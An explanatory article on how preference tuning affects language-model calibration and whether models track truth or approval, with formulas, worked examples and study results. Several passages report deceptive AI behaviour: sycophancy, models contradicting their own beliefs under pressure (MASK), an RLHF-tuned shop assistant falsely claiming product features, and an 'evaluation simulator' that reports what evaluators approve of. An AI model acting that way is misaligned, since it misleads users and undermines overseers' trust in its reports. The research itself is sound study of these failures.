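# Calibration before and after preference tuning as evidence that a language model tracks truth

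## Calibration, preference tuning, and what would separate truth from approval

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. When the text ends in a question, the probability of each possible answer can be read as the model's confidence in it. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. When a calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right.

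Base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Further training on human preferences tends to worsen calibration, even where accuracy improves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) summarize the literature this way in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and the best-known example is in OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

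This may mean that the base model tracks truth and the tuned model tracks what people approve of, but the calibration numbers fit other explanations too. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what each kind of training rewards and what each measure detects. The evidence also comes mostly from older or openly released models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

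### From text prediction to preferred answers

A developer first pretrains the network on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, followed by loosely related facts and stray web-page text.

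Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to respond in a question-and-answer format.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of outputs. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who ranked outputs for the same prompt. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs with a high predicted reward. The researchers said that the target was the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the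 contractors and themselves.

The usual reward model assumes that a rater's choice between answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their rewards $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The language model then maximises expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

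$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So for any two answers, ideal tuning multiplies the starting odds by $\exp\big((r_1-r_2)/\beta\big)$. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% and its only rival 40%, and the reward gap comes to $2\beta$ in favour of the first. The odds go from 1.5 to about 11, and 60% becomes 92%, whether or not the raters had any idea which answer was correct. (Real training only approximates this optimum.)

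Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. RLHF and DPO together make up preference tuning. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. It only has to be judged better than the other answer, and both may be wrong.

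Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3* and gave a reward only when a program had verified the completion. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which uses the same method, lists the typical material as mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, and instructions for which a fixed rule can test whether the model complied.

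The checkpoints of the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model suggest that rewarding preferred replies and rewarding correct answers have different effects. DPO raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers its replies, from 30.4 to 49.8, while its MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised MATH to 67.3 but AlpacaEval 2 only to 51.4. The effects overlap somewhat, since DPO also raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 84.4 to 86.6. A simple right-or-wrong check also doesn't account for confidence, so a right answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%.

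### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each bin $B_m$:

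$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

Two other measures fill gaps that ECE leaves. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

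$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer $x^+$ has a higher confidence score $\hat{s}$ than a randomly chosen wrong answer $x^-$:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(\hat{s}(x^+) > \hat{s}(x^-)\big)$$

Ties count as half, a random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table below uses the same 200 answers as the example and changes only the confidence assigned to each.

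| Confidence on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 65% on everything | 0 | 0.228 | 0.500 |

The bottom row is a trick that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about. Giving the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer drives ECE to zero, but the confidence then doesn't indicate which answers to trust. AUROC detects this trick but not miscalibration, since it is the same in the first two rows.

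A model can be perfectly calibrated without any knowledge of the subject. If it puts 25% on every option of a four-choice test, it can only pick at random, and it is right a quarter of the time, which matches its confidence. That confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). Its Brier score on the chosen answers is still 0.1875, better than any in the table, because it is easy to forecast whether an answer is right when most answers are wrong. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between models of similar accuracy on the same questions.

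Small differences in published ECE between papers mean little, because papers group predictions differently. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Some researchers take confidence from token probabilities and others from a percentage that the model states in words, and a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other. Kadavath and colleagues describe the standard for a right answer as accepted truth "according to humans", which makes no practical difference for capital cities but matters a good deal where the accepted answer could be mistaken.

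The last piece of apparatus is temperature. A network first computes a raw score $z_k$, a logit, for each option $k$, and then converts the scores to probabilities. The temperature $T$ sets how sharply:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the options' probabilities more equal, and one below 1 concentrates probability on the leading option. The order of the options never changes, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. If every question in the worked example had two options, $T = 2.5$ would turn 90% into 71% and 60% into 54%. ECE would fall from 0.10 to about 0.03, and AUROC would not change. Kadavath and colleagues found that this same temperature largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF model. If adjusting one number can correct most of the miscalibration, the tuned model's probabilities have probably kept most of their information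 about which answers are right.

### Two hypotheses and the ratio between them

A model tracks truth to the extent that its answers vary with the facts, even when people would approve of a different answer. It tracks approval to the extent that its answers vary with what a user or rater would favour, even when the favoured answer is false. A model could track truth in arithmetic and approval in product advice.

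An observation $E$ favours one hypothesis over the other only by the ratio of the probabilities they give it:

$$\frac{P(\text{truth} \mid E)}{P(\text{approval} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{truth})}{P(\text{approval})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{truth})}{P(E \mid \text{approval})}$$

Suppose researchers give a model a trivia test on which the raters know every answer, and its ECE is below 0.05. Raters who know the answers favour correct ones, so a model that tracks approval should do about as well on this test as a model that tracks truth. If the result has a probability of 0.8 under each hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between the hypotheses do not change. Adding a thousand questions of the same kind would measure the ECE more precisely but still would not change the odds.

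Some improvements from preference tuning don't show whether a model tracks truth or approval. On tasks such as summarisation, where the output should contain only what the input contains, Ouyang and colleagues found that their tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is a real gain for users, but a rater can check a summary against its source, so we would expect the gain in either case.

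Suppose a user writes that they are sure Sydney is the capital of Australia, then asks the model to name the capital. As invented probabilities, a truth-tracking model that has learned the fact answers "Canberra" with probability 0.9, and an approval-tracking model does so with probability 0.3, since some users like being corrected. "Canberra" then favours truth-tracking by 3 to 1, and "Sydney" favours approval-tracking by 7 to 1. Eight correct answers to ten such questions would give a ratio of $3^8/7^2$, about 134 to 1 for truth-tracking, if the questions were independent, though questions built on one template may not be. The strength of this evidence depends on the gap between 0.9 and 0.3, which an experimenter creates by choosing cases where a false answer would please the user. Experiments on sycophancy, the habit of changing or shading an answer to agree with the user, use such cases.

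By this standard, a rise in ECE after preference tuning is weaker evidence of approval-tracking than it looks. If raters like a confident tone, a model that tracks approval should become overconfident. But training against an answer key could also leave a model overconfident on new questions, because answers earn no credit for expressing doubt. The ratio may well favour approval-tracking, but ECE alone can't show by how much.

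*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same ambiguity can arise in training. It compares an honest agent, which reports its own best guess, with an "evaluation simulator", which reports what the evaluator would judge to be true. In the paper's example, developers train a model to label code as correct or incorrect, using a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, both policies earn full reward, and they differ only on code whose bugs the engineer would miss.

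They prove that a training method with no preference between equally capable agents may produce the simulator, even when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. If the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent is the simulator. The first theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible but not how likely it is, and real training methods may favor the simulator or disfavor it.

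The ratio also doesn't account for a third hypothesis, and at least one is serious, which is that a model may follow what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test for this on models still in pretraining. The prompt contains example claims that are obviously true or obviously false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims are surprising truths (a day on Mercury is longer than its year) and common misconceptions. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between following truth and following what sounds true, with no steady improvement, so a model can drift from truth before preference tuning begins.

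### Capability, reporting and orientation

"The model knows the answer" can mean several things. Capability means that the model has the information, in its weights or in the prompt. Reporting means that its output expresses the information. Orientation is what the output is selected for, such as truth or approval. Rafailov and colleagues give an example of capability without reporting. Developers want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but they do not want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

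Researchers can use a linear probe to look for capability without relying on the model's output. At each layer, the network turns the text into a list of numbers, an activation vector $h$. A researcher collects these vectors for statements labelled true or false and fits a simple classifier, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, to predict the labels. The fitted weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and if true and false statements separate along it, researchers call it a truth direction. Good accuracy on new statements shows that the activations contain information correlated with the labels, in a form that a simple classifier can use. That information could reflect truth or another property that happened to accompany truth in the labelled set, and the model may not use it when it answers.

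Behavioural tests can also distinguish a model's capability from its reporting. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent reply as its belief. They then test whether the model contradicts that belief when the situation rewards a false statement. GPT-4o did so in 44.5% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty, defined as not contradicting those beliefs, fell (−0.60). Some of the prompts call for text that would mislead a third party, such as a press statement, so some of the contradictions may come from following instructions. The results are good evidence that reporting can fail while capability is intact, but they are less clear about orientation.

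*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about orientation, because the reward is known. It tests Llama-3-8b in a simulated shop, before and after RLHF for user satisfaction. The assistant had private information about each product, and the user wanted a particular feature. The table gives the share of replies claiming that the product had that feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
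|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A researcher who tested only products with the feature would have seen accuracy rise by ten points. The other two rows, where the truth would disappoint the customer, show what the tuning selected for. The association between the facts and the claims (Cramér's V, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect) fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

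The model seems to have kept its capability. The information was still in the prompt, and when Liang and colleagues put the question in multiple-choice form, the model's probabilities had not degraded as much as its claims. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about it. But multiple-choice probabilities are also outputs, so this compares two ways of reporting. A probe on the activations would be a more independent check.

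## The first measurements in Anthropic's models and GPT-4

Much of the later work on calibration in language models builds on a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights). All four were pretrained with the same setup on 850 billion tokens, so differences between them mostly reflect size. They tested a model after RLHF in only one short experiment.

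### Base models on lettered questions

The prompt gave a question, a list of options marked (A), (B), (C) and so on, and then the word "Answer". The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. They did this for every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups, and for MMLU and some harder tests of logic and reading. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated, and in almost all cases calibration improved with size. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, calibration had no visible relation to accuracy.

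Calibration also improved with few-shot prompts, which put several solved questions before the real one. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) later traced part of this improvement to the answer format in Meta's Llama models. Without examples, a base model may well start its reply with something other than an answer letter. This leaves little probability for the letters, so the model looks underconfident. Five solved questions show it the expected format, and its remaining uncertainty is then mostly about the answer.

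Labeling the answer options with letters matters for a similar reason. Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration in BIG-Bench's default format, where the model has to write the answer out. A model that is confident about the first US president may still split its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer phrasings, so no single wording gets the full amount.

Lettered options also make the task easier, because the model only has to compare the listed answers. The researchers tested whether it could judge each answer on its own by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell a long way and calibration got worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it twenty solved examples didn't help. So the good results on lettered questions partly reflect an ability to compare options, which a model could do fairly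 well by picking whatever most resembles a textbook answer.

The large base models were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, when they could see the answer options. This is more interesting than calibration on ordinary trivia, since many people would agree with the wrong options. But a model can be calibrated without rejecting the misconceptions, as long as its confidence is lower where they mislead it.

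### P(True) and P(IK)

For open questions, which have no list of options, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, school mathematics and programming. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

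With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for most answers and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration much more than discrimination, which suggests that the model could already rank its answers but didn't put its probabilities on the right scale. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mostly where answers were short.

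A base model has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's. Chat models do, because the conversation format marks who wrote what, but this introduces a bias. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. P(True) can therefore mean something different before and after post-training, even when the wording is identical.

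P(IK), short for "I know", is an estimate made before anyone proposes an answer, and it requires extra training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They then added a small output to the network and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the share of correct answers. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two-thirds.

The largest models' P(IK) was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions but often not on other kinds of task, as the results for the 52-billion-parameter model show. The right-hand columns are for a version that was also trained on the arithmetic, story and programming tasks. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

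| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

In arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia could rank questions very well by whether it would get them right, but its probabilities were at the wrong level. On the story task it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying 50% every time. On the whole, the errors on new tasks ran towards underconfidence. (The low Brier scores on GSM8K mostly reflect how many of those problems the model failed.)

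P(IK) did change sensibly with the information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

Another worry is that P(IK) only measures how hard a question is in general. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different data, using the TriviaQA questions that only one of the two got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the second got right. For the second model, the corresponding averages were 0.477 and 0.409. So P(IK) depends partly on the particular model, but the gap of about 0.06 is small.

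The researchers say that their analysis doesn't separate "the truth" from "what humans say", and that pretraining is a form of imitating people. Next-token training rewards accurate probabilities about text, so we would expect a model to be calibrated on questions like these whether it tracks truth or has only learned what people write.

### The temperature repair

For their short RLHF experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had tuned, from the same family of base models, to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor on three tests, but the same temperature of 2.5 moved the calibration curves most of the way back to the diagonal on all of them.

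A small calculation shows why one number could do this. Suppose a base model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to the other, and tuning raises both probabilities to the power of 2.5 before rescaling them to add up to 1:

$$\frac{0.7^{2.5}}{0.7^{2.5}+0.3^{2.5}} \approx \frac{0.410}{0.410+0.049} \approx 0.89$$

The split is now about 89 to 11. If the base model was calibrated, answers like this one are still right 70% of the time, so the tuned model is overconfident by 19 points. A temperature of 2.5 raises the probabilities to the power of 1/2.5, which restores the 70 to 30 split exactly. The first answer has the higher probability throughout.

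This is sharpening, a shift of probability towards the answers a model already favours. Preference tuning produces it when raters' rewards rise with the model's confidence. But the reward could also favour the wrong answer. Suppose the base model gives 60% to the truth and 40% to a popular falsehood, and tuning on raters' preference for the falsehood multiplies its odds by 3.5. The tuned model then gives the falsehood 70%. A temperature of 2.5 lowers this to 58%, which is less overconfident but still makes the falsehood more probable than the truth.

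If tuning had done this on many of the test questions, and by different amounts, a single temperature probably wouldn't have corrected calibration on three separate tests. The correction is therefore decent evidence that tuning had mostly sharpened the model's answers on those tests. It is weaker evidence about whether the model tracks truth or approval, because raters had little reason to prefer wrong answers to most of these questions. The experiment also reported only calibration curves, so it can't show whether the base and tuned models ranked the options alike.

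Kadavath and colleagues cite another sign of sharpening from earlier work at Anthropic on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's calibration on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training. The base model's points lie almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE is 0.074, about ten times as large.

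After post-training, the average gap is still only seven percentage points, and the base model's figure probably looks better than it would under another common method. OpenAI binned the model's confidence in all four options, including those it didn't choose. When a model gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others, three of its four predictions are easy. Kadavath and colleagues calculated ECE from the top answer only, which they note gives a larger number than using every option. The choice of method doesn't affect the comparison between the two GPT-4 plots.

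Lost knowledge doesn't seem to explain the change in calibration, since the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. The plots show calibration only before and after post-training, so it is harder to tell which part of post-training caused the change. Sharpening is a plausible explanation, but the published plots can't confirm it because OpenAI didn't show how a temperature adjustment would have affected calibration.

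In the same report, however, RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, where the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4 rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. In another, it was asked about a guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor, and it chose Presley when the answer was Perkins.

RLHF raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA but made its calibration worse. The two measurements come from different tests, but they are enough to show that neither can substitute for the other. Someone who had seen only the calibration plots might have concluded that RLHF made GPT-4 less truthful, even though its TruthfulQA score rose.

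The TruthfulQA gain is also limited evidence of truth-tracking. OpenAI didn't check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may be memorisation. TruthfulQA is designed to distinguish the truth from what people often say, not from what a careful rater would approve of, so a model that tracks approval could improve on it too.

### Early disagreements

The GPT-4 plots did not show whether preference tuning caused the worse calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attributed most of the damage to the earlier step of supervised fine-tuning, which they call instruction tuning. They started from LLaMA-7B and used two training sets, Alpaca, whose responses came from an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, which came from human volunteers. They measured calibration on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia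 articles and on MMLU.

Training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and in nearly every run calibration got worse as training went on. The human-written data did less harm, and one pass through it slightly improved calibration on MMLU. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's examples are too similar to one another. They then ran three passes of RLHF on the Alpaca model and found no significant further harm.

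There are two reasons to give that last result little weight. The preference data were GPT-4's rankings of responses from several models, so the training used no human preferences directly. The researchers also used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their own instruction-tuning runs, LoRA had kept the damage slight, with ECE often changing by around 0.001 as training continued, so it may also be why the RLHF stage looked harmless.

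A study by He and colleagues compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with tuned versions across seven tasks and found that every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base. When they followed 7-billion-parameter models through the stages, both supervised fine-tuning and preference learning raised confidence, whether or not accuracy improved. Solved examples in the prompt, which had greatly improved the base models' calibration, barely changed that of the tuned models. These results agree with Zhu and colleagues that harm to calibration can begin before preference tuning, but not that preference tuning adds no further harm.

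*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models are markedly overconfident after DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration that reinforcement learning has damaged.

Researchers also disagreed about how to measure a tuned model's confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) confirmed that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities. They then asked five tuned models to state a probability in words or numbers, which is called verbalized confidence. Most of these models came from companies that didn't release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and calculating the share that matched the most common one. The table compares the ECE of that sampled confidence with the ECE when the model gave four guesses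 and a probability for each. SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
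| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

The stated probabilities are better calibrated than the sampled ones in almost every case, but much of the gain comes from asking for several guesses. When GPT-4 gave only one guess on SciQ, its ECE was 0.201, hardly better than the 0.219 from sampling. Claude 2 did slightly worse with one guess than with sampling.

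Better calibration also didn't always mean that confidence was more useful for picking out errors. Tian and colleagues measured how accuracy rises as one drops the least confident answers, with 1 as the best score. On TriviaQA, stating four guesses moved GPT-4 from 0.950 to 0.959, but Llama-2-70B-Chat fell from 0.865 to 0.816 and Claude 1 from 0.915 to 0.814. (This score also depends on how many answers are right, so the change of prompt may account for some of the drop.)

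Adjusting the temperature helped less here than it had for Kadavath and colleagues. Fitting a temperature to GPT-4's sampled confidence on TruthfulQA reduced the ECE only from 0.445 to 0.334. Sampling may be part of the reason, because if all ten sampled answers agree, the estimated confidence is 100%, and no temperature can lower it, even if the model's true probability was 90%.

These results suggest that the tuned models still had usable information about their own errors, and that the right prompt could bring it out. They don't show that stated confidence is reliable in general. The data company Scale AI compared several later OpenAI models' stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The calibration error of o1, from December 2024, was 83%, against 45% for the random numbers. The best of the models, o3, had an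 error of 34%, against 36% for the random numbers, which was not a significant improvement.

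## Why pretraining makes models calibrated

Base models' calibration on lettered questions isn't very surprising, because the answer is a single token and pretraining adjusts the probabilities of single tokens. Calibration on open questions is harder to explain, because one answer can be worded in many ways and nothing in pretraining measures meaning. Even so, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are often well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, and they proposed a mechanism that would explain it.

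### Semantic confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues ask a model the same question many times and group the replies by meaning. They call the grouping rule a collapsing function, $B$. It takes a question and a reply and returns a category, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all get the same category.

Suppose a model gives ten replies when asked for the capital of France. Seven mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin. The most common meaning, Paris, counts as the model's answer, and its share of the replies, 70%, is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if its answers are right 70% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

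Ten samples only estimate the underlying quantity. The model's true probability for a category $k$ is the total probability of every reply $z$ that $B$ puts there, given the question $x$:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x), \qquad \text{semantic confidence} = \max_k \pi_x(k)$$

This avoids splitting probability between different wordings of the same answer, as happened with open answers in Kadavath and colleagues' work. But a model can be calibrated under one way of grouping answers and not under another.

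### Overconfidence as avoidable loss

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose that on some large set of questions a model's semantic confidence is 70%, but its top answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that comes from choosing between the top answer and everything else is

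$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696 \text{ nats}$$

If the model lowered its confidence to 60% on all of these questions, this would fall to

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673 \text{ nats}$$

The model can make this gain just by applying a rule that turns 70% into 60%, without learning new facts or finding out which of its answers are wrong.

The same reasoning works for any confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$. Multiply the probability of every reply in the top category by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The change in loss is

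$$\Delta L(\tau) = -a\tau + \ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right), \qquad \Delta L'(0) = c - a$$

If confidence exceeds accuracy, the slope at zero is positive and a small decrease in $\tau$ lowers the loss. If confidence is below accuracy, the slope is negative and a small increase in $\tau$ lowers the loss. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no change in $\tau$ can lower the loss.

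Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated for a given grouping exactly when no rule for changing its semantic confidence would lower its loss. They call the second property local loss optimality. They also prove an approximate version, in which nearly calibrated models are nearly locally loss-optimal and vice versa. The idea comes from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), in which Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues asked why networks that fall well short of the best possible predictor can still be calibrated. They answered that a predictor only has to be good enough that simple adjustments to its outputs won't reduce the loss by much.

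Nakkiran and colleagues then conjecture that if a model could easily learn a correction that lowers its loss, it has already learned it during pretraining. This is plausible for models that developers train at great expense to reduce this loss. A theorem about simpler settings supports the conjecture, but no one has proved it for language models as developers train them in practice.

The assumption also depends on when training stops. Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on the same kind of loss as language models were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers decide when to stop training. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue after the loss on new images has started to rise, while language model developers watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

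It remains to show that the correction is easy to learn, which is not obvious because a language model writes one token at a time. In the example, going from 70% to 60% means multiplying the probability of every Paris reply by about 0.64 before rescaling. To do this token by token, the model has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

where $g$ is the chance that a reply continuing with that token will end up meaning Paris. If the reply opens with "Paris", $g$ is 1 and the factor is 0.64. If it opens with "Rome", $g$ is 0 and the factor is 1. An opening "The" could lead to either city, and if $g$ is 0.7 the factor is 0.75.

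So before it writes anything, the model needs an estimate of its likely answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has these estimates throughout the reply, a small extra circuit can make the correction. This shows that a slightly larger model could represent the correction, but not that training would find it. Of the three steps, only the equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality has a full proof.

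The estimate is about the model's own answers, whether or not they are right. A model that cannot identify the winner of an obscure election only has to predict that its answers will be spread over many names.

### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct. Five solved examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, with a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). They sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1.

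Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered briefly or in a sentence, and no other group was reliably calibrated. Even models with under a billion parameters did well, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that calibration on multiple-choice questions with lettered options improved with size. The mechanism fits the newer result, since a weak model can still predict how it tends to answer.

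The table gives calibration errors for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct, which consists mostly of competition-level problems. The measure is a smoothed version of ECE.

| Model | Base, brief | Base, sentence | Base, chain-of-thought | Tuned, brief | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
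| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An overconfident model can have an error of 0.94 only if it is wrong on about 94% of the questions or more and gives nearly the same answer every time. It is no surprise that models fail competition problems when they have to answer at once. But the base models, in the same position, gave confidences that matched how often they were right. (A problem with the answer format could also have inflated the tuned models' errors in this column.)

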